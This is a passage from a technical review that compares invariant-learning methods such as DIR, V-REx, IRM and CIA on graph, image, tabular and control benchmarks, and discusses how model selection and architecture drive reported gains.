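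For Spurious-Motif, they decided when to stop training using a validation set in which base and motif were unrelated. As in the two-piece experiments, this set is a second environment and contains information that the training data lack. All the methods used it, so the comparison between them is fair, but someone with only biased data could not have selected these models.

The gain from "selection and exchange" combines the effect of the exchange with that of a different network, because DIR doesn't use the plain network that ERM trained. SAG Pool is a partial control, since it also keeps only the highest-scoring part of each graph but trains with ERM and exchanges nothing. The lead of DIR without the variance term over SAG Pool is 0.6 points on the balanced data, 0.0 at a bias of 0.5, 2.2 at 0.7 and 3.5 at 0.9. This suggests that the exchange helps against a strong shortcut. But SAG Pool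 selects nodes instead of edges, and its results vary a lot between runs, with standard errors of up to 7.5 points.

Chen and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison using GREA, which exchanges complements as DIR does but has no variance term. Over eight datasets of molecules, sentences and coloured digits, GREA averaged 62.4, while a network with the same kind of subgraph selector and ordinary ERM training averaged 65.0. GREA scored higher on only two of the eight datasets, so exchanging complements to augment the data is not reliably useful either.

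In Wu and colleagues' experiments on MNIST-75sp, V-REx scored 6 points higher than ERM, although its "environments" were random groups of training graphs. The penalty could therefore only have measured sampling noise, as with the random halves in the two-piece experiments. Every method scored close to the 10% expected from guessing on this dataset, so the gain is weak evidence that V-REx learned causal features.

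The complement classifier, which sees only what DIR has discarded, was right on 81.1% of the Graph-SST2 test sentences. That is almost as accurate as ERM on the whole sentence (81.4%) and only 2.2 points below DIR. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to the weakness of non-causal features, but the high accuracy is more striking. Either the linking words predict the sentiment nearly as well as the emotional ones, or, more plausibly, many emotional words remain in the complement. A word can belong to both parts, since DIR divides the edges and then gives each part every node that its edges touch. Exchanging complements on this dataset would then attach the sentiment of one sentence to another without changing the label.

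### Covariate and concept shift in GOOD

Spurious-Motif changes the size of the graphs and the shortcut at the same time. *GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark that separates such changes. A *covariate shift* changes which inputs occur but not how the label depends on them. A *concept shift* changes the relation between some feature and the label, as in DIR's original problem, where the base predicts the motif. With coloured digits, the covariate version trains on five colours unrelated to the digit and tests on a new colour. In the concept version, each of ten colours goes mostly with one digit during training and with no particular digit in the test.

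Gui and colleagues compared ten methods on 34 shifted splits of 11 datasets. They gave V-REx the true environments and used a shifted validation set to help choose the final models. The table shows some of their results for whole graphs. Scores are ROC-AUC for HIV and accuracy for the other datasets.

| Dataset and feature that shifts | Shift | ERM | V-REx | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif, base | Covariate | 68.7 | 71.5 | 61.5 |
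| Motif, base | Concept | 81.4 | 81.6 | 72.1 |
| Motif, size | Covariate | 51.7 | 52.7 | 50.4 |
| Motif, size | Concept | 70.8 | 70.2 | 56.3 |
| Digits, colour | Covariate | 28.6 | 28.5 | 20.6 |
| Digits, colour | Concept | 42.9 | 43.3 | 22.7 |
| HIV, size | Covariate | 59.9 | 58.5 | 57.1 |
| HIV, size | Concept | 63.3 | 60.2 | 72.6 |

The second row is the closest independent test of DIR's central claim, because the bases correlate with the label in training and there is no longer a size shift. ERM gets 81.4% right there, and DIR is 9 points worse. DIR beats ERM on three of the 20 whole-graph splits. All three are concept shifts in molecules, and DIR is the best of all the methods on them. Its gain over ERM is 9 points in the last row of the table, and 0.6 and 1.5 points on the other two splits.

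DIR does poorly partly because it learns the basic task badly. Under the covariate shift in colour, it correctly classified only 31% of new digits in colours seen in training, compared with 78% for ERM. Gui and colleagues also point out that DIR only recombines representations it already has and creates no new domains, so it doesn't help with unseen colours.

DIR did worst at predicting a number. Its error in predicting the constrained solubility of molecules in the ZINC dataset was two to three times ERM's. *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression* (2025) repeated this test with the same architecture and settings for every method, and DIR's error was still 1.8 to 2.6 times ERM's. One likely reason is that DIR multiplies its prediction by $\sigma(b)$ during training. When the output is a single number, this factor shrinks the prediction instead of shifting weight between classes. If the factor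 is typically one half, training pushes the rationale branch towards twice the right answer, and DIR uses that branch alone at test time.

V-REx has a better record in GOOD. It is the best of the ten methods on 7 of the 34 splits, and it beats ERM on 21, ties on 3 and loses on 10. But the differences are small, and V-REx leads ERM by an average of only 0.1 points on the 16 splits that classify whole graphs. The design of the concept shifts may partly explain the small lead. Gui and colleagues gave the training environments similar correlations, because a mixture of very different ones would have weakened the shortcut. This leaves little variation for the penalty to act on.

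Over the eight datasets that Chen and colleagues tested, V-REx averages 67.2 and ERM 65.8. Most of the difference comes from the coloured digits, where V-REx scored 30.7, with a standard deviation of 11.8, and ERM scored 21.6. Without that dataset, the averages are 72.4 and 72.1. Chen and colleagues' own method, GALA, averages 74.3 on the other seven datasets and scores 68.9 on the coloured digits.

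### Reruns with newer methods and networks

Later comparisons mostly agree with these results. In *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization*, Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2025) report results on 13 splits from GOOD and from DrugOOD, a collection of tests for drug discovery. V-REx beats ERM on three of the splits, and DIR beats ERM only on the split of sentence data. When new bases appear in the motif graphs, DIR classifies 40.0% correctly, compared with 63.8% for ERM.

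Their own method, IDG, also selects a subgraph, but it uses neither environments nor exchanges. They observed that a graph network's internal representation tends to have a smaller norm when the input is unlike the training data. IDG therefore favours subgraphs whose representations have a large norm, on the assumption that the causal part varies least between environments. It scores 82.5% on the new bases and 55.3% on the coloured digits, where ERM scores 27.8%. A second table in the same paper gives 77.8% for the new bases. As with DIR, the term that gives the method its name accounts for only part of the gain. Without the norm term, IDG still scores 76.1% on the new bases and 49.6% on the digits in the second table.

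The choice of network can matter far more than any of these objectives. Niv and Rabin (2025), in *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities*, trained three types of network with ERM, V-REx and five other methods on four covariate shifts from GOOD. The first type passes information only between neighbours, apart from one extra node that is linked to all the others, and is the standard choice in GOOD. The second is a transformer, in which every node can use information from every other node. The third combines the two. Test accuracies for ERM and V-REx were as follows:

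| Network | Method | Digits, colour | Motif, size | Motif, base | Sentences, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | ERM | 28.7 | 37.2 | 47.2 | 69.6 |
| Neighbours | V-REx | 26.0 | 37.0 | 35.1 | 65.0 |
| Transformer | ERM | 23.4 | 88.3 | 92.5 | 78.2 |
| Transformer | V-REx | 28.8 | 87.1 | 65.0 | 75.5 |
| Combined | ERM | 87.0 | 84.2 | 92.2 | 80.9 |
| Combined | V-REx | 87.7 | 65.1 | 68.0 | 78.8 |

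Changing the network raises ERM's accuracy on the coloured digits by 58 points, whereas adding the V-REx penalty lowers accuracy in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The combined network with plain ERM scores higher than IDG's reported results on the colours and the new bases, but about 3 points lower on the sentences.

V-REx's worst losses are probably due to tuning. In the test on motif graphs with new bases, its accuracy with the combined network also fell on familiar bases, from 94% to 80%, which suggests the penalty was too strong. Niv and Rabin chose their models with validation data from the training distribution. This is more realistic than using shifted data, but it gave them no way to check whether a penalty helps on new bases.

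These results also change how to read the earlier tables. The network's accuracy on new bases rises from 47% with ERM to 92% after a change of architecture, so a shortcut in the data was not the only cause of its low accuracy. All the bases in this split are unrelated to the label, so a variance penalty has no correlation to remove.

### Molecular properties

Results on molecules show no comparable gain. In DrugOOD, models predict how strongly molecules act on a biological target, and are tested on new laboratory assays, new scaffolds (the ring systems and the links between them) or new molecule sizes. DIR scores below ERM on all six DrugOOD splits in the comparison by Qiu and colleagues, and V-REx scores below it on five. V-REx is 1.9 points above ERM on one split with new assays and 5.2 points below it on one with new sizes.

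Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft causal learning for generalized molecule property prediction*, question whether a molecule can be divided into a causal and an irrelevant part. Ethanol and phenol both contain a hydroxyl group, but they differ in solubility because the group is attached to different structures. Swapping the rest of the molecule while keeping the label fixed would treat the two as equivalent. Their method, CauEMO, models the surroundings and lets them influence the prediction. It creates new molecules by attaching other fragments to functional groups, within the limits on how many bonds an atom can form, and then combines the representations of the two parts using attention.

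On another set of six DrugOOD splits, CauEMO averages 73.7 and DIR 69.3. The rows for ordinary networks in this comparison are unusable because they repeat figures from the paper's table on other datasets. But several other rows exactly match those of Chen and colleagues, who report 70.5 for ERM on the same six splits. Compared with that figure, DIR again scores slightly lower than ERM.

DIR does better in Li and colleagues' tests on four standard molecular datasets:

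| Method | Molhiv | BBBP | SIDER | MUTAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain graph network (GIN) | 75.9 | 66.5 | 56.2 | 89.4 |
| GSAT | 76.5 | 69.1 | 59.2 | 96.4 |
| DIR | 76.3 | 69.7 | 58.8 | 96.0 |
| CauEMO | 77.9 | 72.3 | 59.9 | 96.9 |

DIR beats the plain network by 3.2 points on average. But GSAT, which selects edges using random noise, gains 3.3 points without exchanging complements or penalising variance. Selecting a subgraph may therefore be enough to explain DIR's advantage on these datasets.

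Li and colleagues also list results on Spurious-Motif. At a bias of 0.9, CauEMO reaches 77.2% and GALA 69.8%, compared with 39.9% for DIR. The DIR figures for biases of 0.7 and 0.9 match those published in 2022, including the margins of error, so they were probably copied from the earlier results. The newer methods may therefore have been tested on a somewhat different version of the dataset. Newer methods have overtaken DIR on its own benchmark, but it remains a common point of comparison, for instance in *Rethinking Graph Generalization through the Lens of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026).

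### Why equal losses are not enough for nodes

In node classification, the task that EERM addresses, a node's label can depend on its neighbours. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs*, give a theoretical reason for V-REx to struggle with such data. In their structural causal model, each node has a causal feature $X_1$ and a spurious feature $X_2$:

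$$Y^e=(\tilde A^e)^k X_1^e+n_1,\qquad X_2^e=(\tilde A^e)^m\,Y^e+n_2+\epsilon^e .$$

The matrix $\tilde A^e$ describes the links in environment $e$. Multiplying by it once replaces each node's value with a weighted combination of its own value and its neighbours' values, and multiplying $k$ times combines values from nodes up to $k$ links, or hops, away. The terms $n_1$ and $n_2$ are noise, and $\epsilon^e$ changes with the environment. The network similarly aggregates information layer by layer. To find the causal predictor, it has to ignore $X_2$ and aggregate $X_1$ over exactly $k$ hops.

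Suppose that the network ignores $X_2$, aggregates $s$ hops and multiplies the result by a weight $\theta$. Its squared error is then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\theta(\tilde A^e)^sX_1^e-(\tilde A^e)^kX_1^e\big\|^2+\text{noise}.$$

With $s=k$ and $\theta=1$, only the noise remains. With the wrong number of hops, the first term depends on the links, which differ between environments. The best $\theta$ therefore differs too, and ignoring the spurious feature no longer gives an invariant solution. A network with a fixed depth may be unable to reach $s=k$. A more flexible network has separate weights in every layer for a node and its neighbours, but requiring equal losses gives only one equation for each additional environment, too few to determine all these weights.

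Wang and colleagues prove that the objectives of V-REx and IRM have more than one solution in this model, some of which use $X_2$. In the corresponding model without a graph, where $Y=X_1+n_1$ and $X_2=Y+n_2+\epsilon^e$, both methods can learn to ignore $X_2$.

A simplified example shows how a spurious feature can even out the losses. Suppose that the nodes form separate groups, with two nodes per group in the first environment and four in the second. A node's label is the average of $X_1$ over its group plus noise of variance 1. If $X_1$ has variance 1 and is independent across nodes, the label has variance 1.5 in the first environment and 1.25 in the second. Let $X_2$ be the label plus further noise, with variance 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second. The predictor $\hat Y=X_2/3$ then has the risks

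$$\tfrac49\times1.5+\tfrac19\times1=\tfrac79\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tfrac49\times1.25+\tfrac19\times2=\tfrac79 .$$

The causal predictor, which averages $X_1$ over the right group, has a risk of 1 in both environments. $X_2/3$ therefore has a lower V-REx objective at any $\lambda$. This predictor does not use $X_1$, so its equal losses do not constrain the number of hops. It fails when $X_2$ becomes noisier. With a noise variance of 10 and groups of two, its risk is 1.78.

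Without the graph, the label would have the same variance in both environments, and any weight on $X_2$ would make the risks unequal. The changing group size adds a second difference between the environments, and the difference in noise can cancel it.

### Aligning nodes of the same class

Wang and colleagues propose cross-environment intra-class alignment (CIA), which takes pairs of nodes with the same label from different environments and penalises the distance between their representations. Such nodes should share the causal pattern but differ in the spurious features, so alignment keeps only the causal pattern. In their model, if the causal pattern of each class is the same in every environment, minimising the CIA objective gives the right weights and the right number of hops.

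CIA requires environment labels. A variant, CIA-LRA, works without them by aligning nearby nodes of the same class. It gives more weight to pairs that have a similar share of neighbours from their own class but a different mix of neighbours from other classes. This weighting assumes that a similar same-class share indicates similar causal features, and that a different mix of other classes indicates different spurious features.

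They tested these methods on node-level splits from GOOD with two types of network. A graph convolutional network (GCN) aggregates neighbours in a fixed way, while a graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Average test accuracies were:

| Method | GAT, covariate | GAT, concept | GCN, covariate | GCN, concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.7 | 59.6 | 57.5 | 60.8 |
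| V-REx | 58.5 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 61.0 |
| CIA | 59.7 | 60.9 | 58.4 | 61.8 |
| CIA-LRA | 61.9 | 63.0 | 59.8 | 65.3 |

V-REx improves on ERM by 0.1 to 0.7 points. More than half of the largest gain comes from one small dataset of university web pages, WebKB, where the standard deviation between runs was 6 to 8 points. CIA improves on ERM by 0.9 to 1.9 points and CIA-LRA by 2.3 to 4.6, so requirements for each class seem to help.

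Too much alignment can also reduce accuracy. In an artificial task with four classes and a strong penalty, CIA removed most of the spurious features, but the causal features gradually became identical, and after about 50 epochs accuracy fell to 25%, the level expected from guessing. CIA-LRA avoided this because it aligns only selected pairs.

EERM, the method whose editors alter the graph to maximise the risk variance, has done poorly in independent tests. Gui and colleagues could not run it on the four splits of a large citation network because it needed too much memory. On the other ten node-level splits, it beat ERM three times, tied once and lost six times. Its best result was 24.6% on WebKB under covariate shift, compared with 14.3% for ERM. When Wang and colleagues repeated that test with the same type of network, they got 16.2% for EERM and 16.1% for ERM.

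They also replaced the variance term in EERM with CIA. With the GAT, accuracy averaged over both kinds of shift rose from 47.3% to 57.3% on the Cora citation network, in the test where the number of links per paper changes, and from 60.7% to 65.0% on an artificial graph with coloured nodes. This suggests that the variance term was lowering the method's accuracy. But ERM reaches 58.3% and 69.9% on the same two tests, and CIA without the editors reaches 59.5% and 71.9%. The editors therefore seem to lower accuracy too, as one would expect if they alter edges on which the labels depend.

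## Results on images, tables and control tasks

With images, a researcher can add a spurious feature by hand and so know exactly what a model should ignore. Colored MNIST is the usual example, and V-REx works well on it. Krueger and colleagues report the following accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Training | Reversed-colour test |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 | 66.1 |
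| Group DRO | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Network that sees only grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

A model that doesn't use colour can reach at most 75% accuracy. V-REx comes within about four percentage points of the network trained without colour, while ERM and group DRO mostly use colour to make their predictions. Results for the three penalties differ by little more than the variation between runs.

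Krueger and colleagues used Arjovsky and colleagues' settings and changed only the penalty. Those settings were tuned on the test set, so the table shows how well V-REx can do when images with reversed colours are already available for tuning.

### Changing the mix of inputs as well

The performance of V-REx and IRM differs more when the training environments also contain different mixes of inputs. Krueger and colleagues made three such versions of Colored MNIST. The environments differed in their share of low digits in the first version, their share of certain individual digits in the second, and which of two shades they used for each colour in the third. V-REx did better than IRM in all three.

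They explain the advantage with a model that cannot distinguish two classes of input, A and B. Suppose that mistaking an A for a B gives a loss of 4, the opposite mistake gives a loss of 1, and 30% of inputs are A in one environment and 50% in the other. ERM always answers A, which gives risks of 0.7 and 0.5, but its risk would rise to 1 if every input were B. Answering A 80% of the time gives a risk of 0.8 for any mix of the classes. This is the only strategy with equal risks in the two environments, and it has the lowest worst-case risk across all mixes. IRM does not respond to changes in the mix alone, so its objective does not favour this strategy.

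To check that IRM had not simply been given bad settings, Krueger and colleagues tried 340 random settings for each degree of shift. Under strong shift, IRM never beat guessing. V-REx beat guessing with 4.4% of settings when the classes were unbalanced, 23.7% when the digits were and 2.0% when the shades were. V-REx can therefore solve these tasks, but most settings fail, and if only 2% work, a search over 20 random settings has a one-in-three chance of including one that works. When the mixes were more alike, IRM succeeded with more settings than V-REx, which more often learned to answer the opposite of what the colour suggests.

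### Linear simulations with unequal noise

The simulations confirm that equal risk is the wrong target when the label is noisier in one environment than in another. Krueger and colleagues repeated the linear tests of Arjovsky and colleagues, in which some features cause the label and others are effects of it. The correct weight on an effect is zero. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated weights, averaged over seven runs. The last column is for a version of V-REx that subtracts the variance of the label from each environment's risk.

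| Label noise | Other conditions | Weights on | IRM | V-REx | V-REx, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | None | Causes | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.816 |
| Equal | None | Effects | 0.001 | 0.008 | 1.417 |
| Equal | Hidden confounder | Causes | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.915 |
| Equal | Hidden confounder | Effects | 0.006 | 0.004 | 1.113 |
| Equal | Inputs mix causes and effects | Causes | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.919 |
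| Unequal | None | Causes | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.771 |
| Unequal | None | Effects | 0.103 | 19.152 | 1.036 |
| Unequal | Inputs mix causes and effects | Causes | 0.039 | 7.765 | 0.860 |

V-REx handles hidden confounding and mixed inputs as long as the noise is equal across environments. When the noise is unequal, its error on the effects is almost 200 times that of IRM. The adjustment meant to allow for different noise levels reduces the largest errors but makes V-REx fail in cases where it worked before. A likely reason is that the label's variance includes the spread of its causes as well as its noise. If the causes vary more in one environment, the adjusted risks of the causal predictor are unequal even when the noise is the same.

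Errors also increase when the training environments are too similar. Yoshida and Slavakis ran a simulation with equal label noise in which one number, $e$, sets the spread of the causes and the noise in the effects. One training environment always had $e=0.2$. When they reduced $e$ in the other from 2 to 0.6, IRM's error on the causes rose from 0.49 to 1.42. The error of their own method, which adds the variance of the IRM penalties across environments, was somewhat lower but also rose, from 0.41 to 1.15.

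### Control tasks with a misleading observation

Krueger and colleagues also tested V-REx in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. They modified tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies and machines. The agent receives a noisy version of the true state, plus one or two of the true state's coordinates without noise, multiplied by a factor $\eta$. This factor is 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other and 3 in the test. The scaled coordinates predict the reward better during training because they have no noise, but their relation to the reward changes with $\eta$. The penalty applies to a part of the network that predicts the next three rewards.

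V-REx outperformed ERM and IRM, on average over ten runs, at making a two-legged figure walk and making a finger spin an object. Some states in such tasks are more predictable than others, which should put V-REx at a disadvantage, but Krueger and colleagues conclude that its robustness to a changing mix of states mattered more.

They had chosen the penalty weight and its timing on a third task, swinging up a pole on a cart. This makes the result more convincing than the Colored MNIST score, because the settings worked on tasks they weren't tuned for, although the cart task had the same kind of spurious feature. The shift also favoured the method, because going from 1 and 2 in training to 3 in testing continues the change between the training environments, as V-REx assumes.

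### DomainBed

In most applications, nobody knows which features are spurious or how they will change. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a set of tests for this situation. Its first version had seven image datasets, nine training methods and three rules for choosing a method's settings. Each environment in turn served as the test environment, and each method was tried with 20 random settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

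ERM beat the best published results by 0.8 to 2.0 points on all four datasets for which they give a direct comparison. They suspect this was due to a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and careful tuning. No method's average exceeded ERM's by more than one point under any selection rule. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) describes DomainBed as having revealed that earlier gains came largely from inconsistent evaluation.

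V-REx was not among the first nine methods, but Krueger and colleagues ran it on the four cheapest datasets. VLCS combines four collections of photographs. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and OfficeHome shows everyday objects in four styles. These are the accuracies in per cent, with settings chosen on the training environments:

| Method | Colored MNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome |
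|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 78.1 | 84.4 | 66.6 |
| V-REx | 52.1 | 77.9 | 85.8 | 66.7 |

The largest gap between V-REx and ERM is 0.8 points, on OfficeHome, where ERM is ahead.

### From 68.7% to 52.1%

V-REx's 68.7% on Colored MNIST is for the reversed environment alone, whereas its 52.1% on DomainBed is an average over three test environments. When the test environment is one of the two with ordinary colours, the training data include the reversed one. The pooled agreement between colour and label is then only 45% or 50%, so even ERM has to use shape. A method that relies on colour when tested on the reversed environment would get about 10% there and up to 75% in each of the other two, averaging at most 53%. The 52.1% therefore suggests that V-REx failed almost completely in the reversed environment.

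The reason is how $\lambda$ is chosen. DomainBed's standard rule holds back part of the training data and selects the model with the highest accuracy on it. When the reversed environment is the test, the earlier example's mixture, which follows colour for a fraction $p$ of the images and shape for the rest, has a validation accuracy of $75+10p$ per cent and a test accuracy of $75-65p$ per cent. The rule therefore favours the settings that suppress colour least, even though they have the lowest test accuracy. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) likewise attributes much of the drop in DomainBed scores to spurious correlations in the validation data.

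Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also selected models using data from the test environment instead of the training environments. IRM's average accuracy on Colored MNIST then rose from 51.8% to 70.2%, while ERM's rose only from 52.0% to 58.5%. The search over settings was the same, so the gains came from the selection rule. IRM could therefore learn to ignore colour, but selecting models on training data did not find the settings that made it do so.

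Leaving out one training environment at a time and validating on it does not help. With only two training environments, each trial model is trained on just one, so the variance of its risk is zero and the validation score cannot depend on $\lambda$. Under this rule, ERM's average fell to 34.2% and IRM's to 36.3%.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, and that any such rule needs assumptions about how the test data relate to the training data. They allow selection on test data only for studying unfinished methods, and point out that with unlimited access one could train on those data, which would often be a better use of them. According to *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), adding a second environment with reversed colours to Colored MNIST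 brought the worst accuracy of standard methods much closer to their median, while adding another environment with the usual colours did not.

### Choosing the penalty without test data

One alternative is to tune on a different dataset, as Krueger and colleagues did in an early experiment with VLCS and PACS. They selected settings by test performance on VLCS, where V-REx scored 73.3% and ERM 71.6%. With the same settings on PACS, V-REx scored 71.1% and ERM 70.6%, so the lead shrank from 1.7 points to 0.5. Both PACS scores are far below the 85.7% that ERM reached on that dataset in DomainBed, which used ResNet-50 instead of the older AlexNet. As with graphs, the network and training procedure mattered much more than the penalty.

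Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function*, test whether a trained network relies on features that vary between environments. They estimate how the network's final part would change if one environment received slightly more weight. If these changes differ greatly between environments, the network probably relies on such features. For comparison, they shuffle the examples into artificial environments and measure the differences again. They recommend models that combine small differences with high accuracy on held-out environments. In their Colored MNIST example, ERM was more accurate than IRM whichever of three environments they held out, but IRM did better over the full range of environments. They acknowledge that the method can detect only features that vary among the available environments.

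### Photographs and materials

V-REx was not reliably better on photographs, even when Qiao and Low selected models using data from the test distribution. Their models started from a ResNet-50 already trained on the large ImageNet collection. In Waterbirds, the background is a shortcut for telling waterbirds from landbirds, and in CelebA, gender is a shortcut for predicting hair colour. The table gives the accuracy on the group that each model classified least accurately, for example waterbirds on land. The standard versions of the datasets treated each of the four groups as an environment, while the versions marked with a plus sign had two environments with different shares of the rare groups.

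| Label noise and method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds+ | CelebA | CelebA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, ERM | 86.7 | 81.5 | 88.1 | 71.7 |
| None, V-REx | 87.4 | 78.3 | 89.3 | 73.9 |
| 10%, ERM | 61.4 | 64.6 | 63.1 | 65.4 |
| 10%, V-REx | 59.2 | 66.6 | 60.2 | 69.9 |

V-REx was ahead in five of the eight comparisons, and its average over all eight was 0.3 points higher. It rarely matched ERM on datasets where the test images come from a new source or have a new style. For instance, with 10% of the labels wrong, V-REx scored 60.6% on OfficeHome and ERM scored 62.2%. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, did best on these datasets.

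Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe data augmentation as a way of removing features, since a model that sees many altered versions of an image becomes insensitive to the alteration. The grey network in the Colored MNIST table is an extreme case of this. If someone knows that colour is spurious, deleting it works better than any of the penalties. A penalty is useful mainly when the spurious feature is unknown or hard to remove.

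Results are more favourable in a study of materials. In *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics*, Yuan, Park and Lejeune (2022) trained networks to predict the change in a block's strain energy when it is stretched in two directions. They created the blocks from MNIST images, with the digit stiffer than its background. In one test, the digit was up to 100 times as stiff as the background in one training environment and up to 90 times in the other, compared with up to 75 and 50 times in the test environments. Other tests changed the relation between input and output, or selected the training examples in a biased way. V-REx, IRM and a third penalty method did better than ERM in most cases, but none was robust to all three kinds of shift. These environments were again artificial, and their designers controlled what changed.

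### Do causal features transfer better in tables?

Records such as credit histories and medical measurements allow a more direct test of the idea behind the penalties, because each column is a meaningful variable. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) notes that such data are widely used but had been largely neglected in tests of distribution shift. In one early attempt, Krueger and colleagues used 37 financial indicators to predict whether a company's value would rise or fall the following year. They treated each year from 2014 to 2018 as an environment and formed 20 tasks, each with three years for training, one for validation and one for testing. V-REx averaged 55.5%, IRM 55.3% and ERM 54.6%, with standard errors or deviations of about five points, so the differences could easily be chance.

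Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, selected causal features by hand instead of learning them. They assembled 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several environments. For each task, they compared models trained on the features that influence the outcome with models trained on all features.

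The first version of Nastl and Hardt's study reports that the models with all features were more accurate than the causal models in every task, in both familiar and new environments. They also found that the causal models' accuracy fell by at least as much when the environment changed. Dropping informative features was expected to lower accuracy in familiar environments, but it was also supposed to make the fall in new environments smaller. According to the final version, recent causal methods for new environments did no better than ordinary models trained on the causal features. Algorithms for discovering causes either failed to run or chose features that worked no better than the hand-picked ones.

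*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) disputes the interpretation of Nastl and Hardt's experiments. Several features classed as causal had a changing relation to the outcome, while some non-causal features had a stable one. The paper argues that the experiments therefore suggest the theory's assumptions failed, and do not test whether causal predictors generalise better when those assumptions hold. This is a fair defence of the theorems, which require an unchanged mechanism and, in many cases, all of the outcome's causes. It is less useful for choosing features in a real task, because Nastl and Hardt's selection is a realistic attempt to follow the theory's advice.

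The result also fits the earlier example with one cause and one effect, where the causal predictor is better only if the effect's own mechanism changes enough.

### Benchmarks without a harmful shift

The same condition applies to image benchmarks. On many of them, models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on shifted data, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that such benchmarks do not test robustness to shortcuts as intended, because their spurious correlations do not change in a way that harms a model relying on them. ERM's good performance on these benchmarks is therefore little evidence of such robustness.

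Colored MNIST shows how large a change must be. If colour agrees with the label for a fraction $a$ of the test images, the mixture that follows colour for a fraction $p$ of the images has an accuracy of

$$0.75+p\,(a-0.75).$$

With $a=0.8$, relying on colour still helps, even though its association with the label is weaker than the training average of 0.85. The shortcut does harm only when $a$ is below 0.75. With $a=0.1$, each point of training accuracy gained through colour lowers test accuracy by 6.5 points, which is the opposite of accuracy on the line. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a more general condition. A dataset is a reliable test of causal representations if the non-causal correlations reverse in the test data or become sufficiently weak compared with the noise.

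Averages may also hide harmful shifts. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the test sets of widely used benchmarks for groups of examples on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse, the reverse of the usual pattern. They found coherent groups, sometimes containing more than half of the test set. Finding some groups is unsurprising because the method searches for them, but groups this large are too big to dismiss as rare exceptions.

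These criticisms weaken the case against variance penalties but are not evidence that the penalties work. If a shortcut does no harm on average, average accuracy will not show the benefit of removing it. But Waterbirds and CelebA measure accuracy on the groups that a shortcut harms, and V-REx had no consistent advantage there either.

### Correlation shift and diversity shift

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of shift and finds that methods suited to one can be of little use for the other. In a *correlation shift*, the same features occur in training and testing, but their relation to the label changes, as on Colored MNIST. In a *diversity shift*, the test data contain features absent from training, such as the lines of a sketch when the training images are photographs, paintings and cartoons.

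This distinction explains much of the difference between the results above. If colour correlations differ between two training environments, the difference shows that colour is unreliable. But equal risk on photographs, paintings and cartoons may reveal nothing about the risk on sketches. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) found this kind of failure in many methods that aim for invariant representations. Their representations became similar across the training environments but not in unseen ones. In other cases, invariance increased everywhere, but the representations of unseen environments became less informative.

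Yoshida and Slavakis's results from 2025 follow the same division. They compared ERM and IRM with their variance-based version of IRM, using a ResNet-18 network throughout. Colored FashionMNIST replaces the digits with pictures of clothing. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Method | Colored MNIST | Colored FashionMNIST | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9 | 28.4 | 76.7 | 57.7 |
| IRM | 64.7 | 74.3 | 75.5 | 58.4 |
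| IRM with variance of the penalties | 68.1 | 74.8 | 75.9 | 58.4 |

On the two datasets with correlation shifts, the variance-based method gains 37 and 46 points over ERM. On the two with diversity shifts, it scores 0.8 points below ERM on one and 0.7 points above it on the other. The variance term itself adds 3.4 points to IRM on Colored MNIST and at most 0.5 on the other datasets.

On Colored MNIST, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy was 57.9 percentage points for ERM and 10.5 for the variance-based method, so ERM gave its wrong answers with high confidence. On PACS, the gaps were almost equal, at 12.8 and 12.9 points.

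Pretraining further complicates the comparison. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that DomainBed's definition of an unseen environment does not cover pretraining data, which may leak information about the test environment. A network pretrained on ImageNet was already trained on many photographs, even if a researcher withholds those in PACS. In Krueger and colleagues' early experiment, ERM with a pretrained network correctly classified 89.4% of the withheld photographs but only 58.4% of the sketches. Photographs may also be easier to classify, so prior exposure may not explain the whole gap.

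Wang, Yao and colleagues reported gains for language models in 2026, but these came from their modified penalty with a trusted anchor. The results therefore do not measure how well ordinary V-REx would perform.
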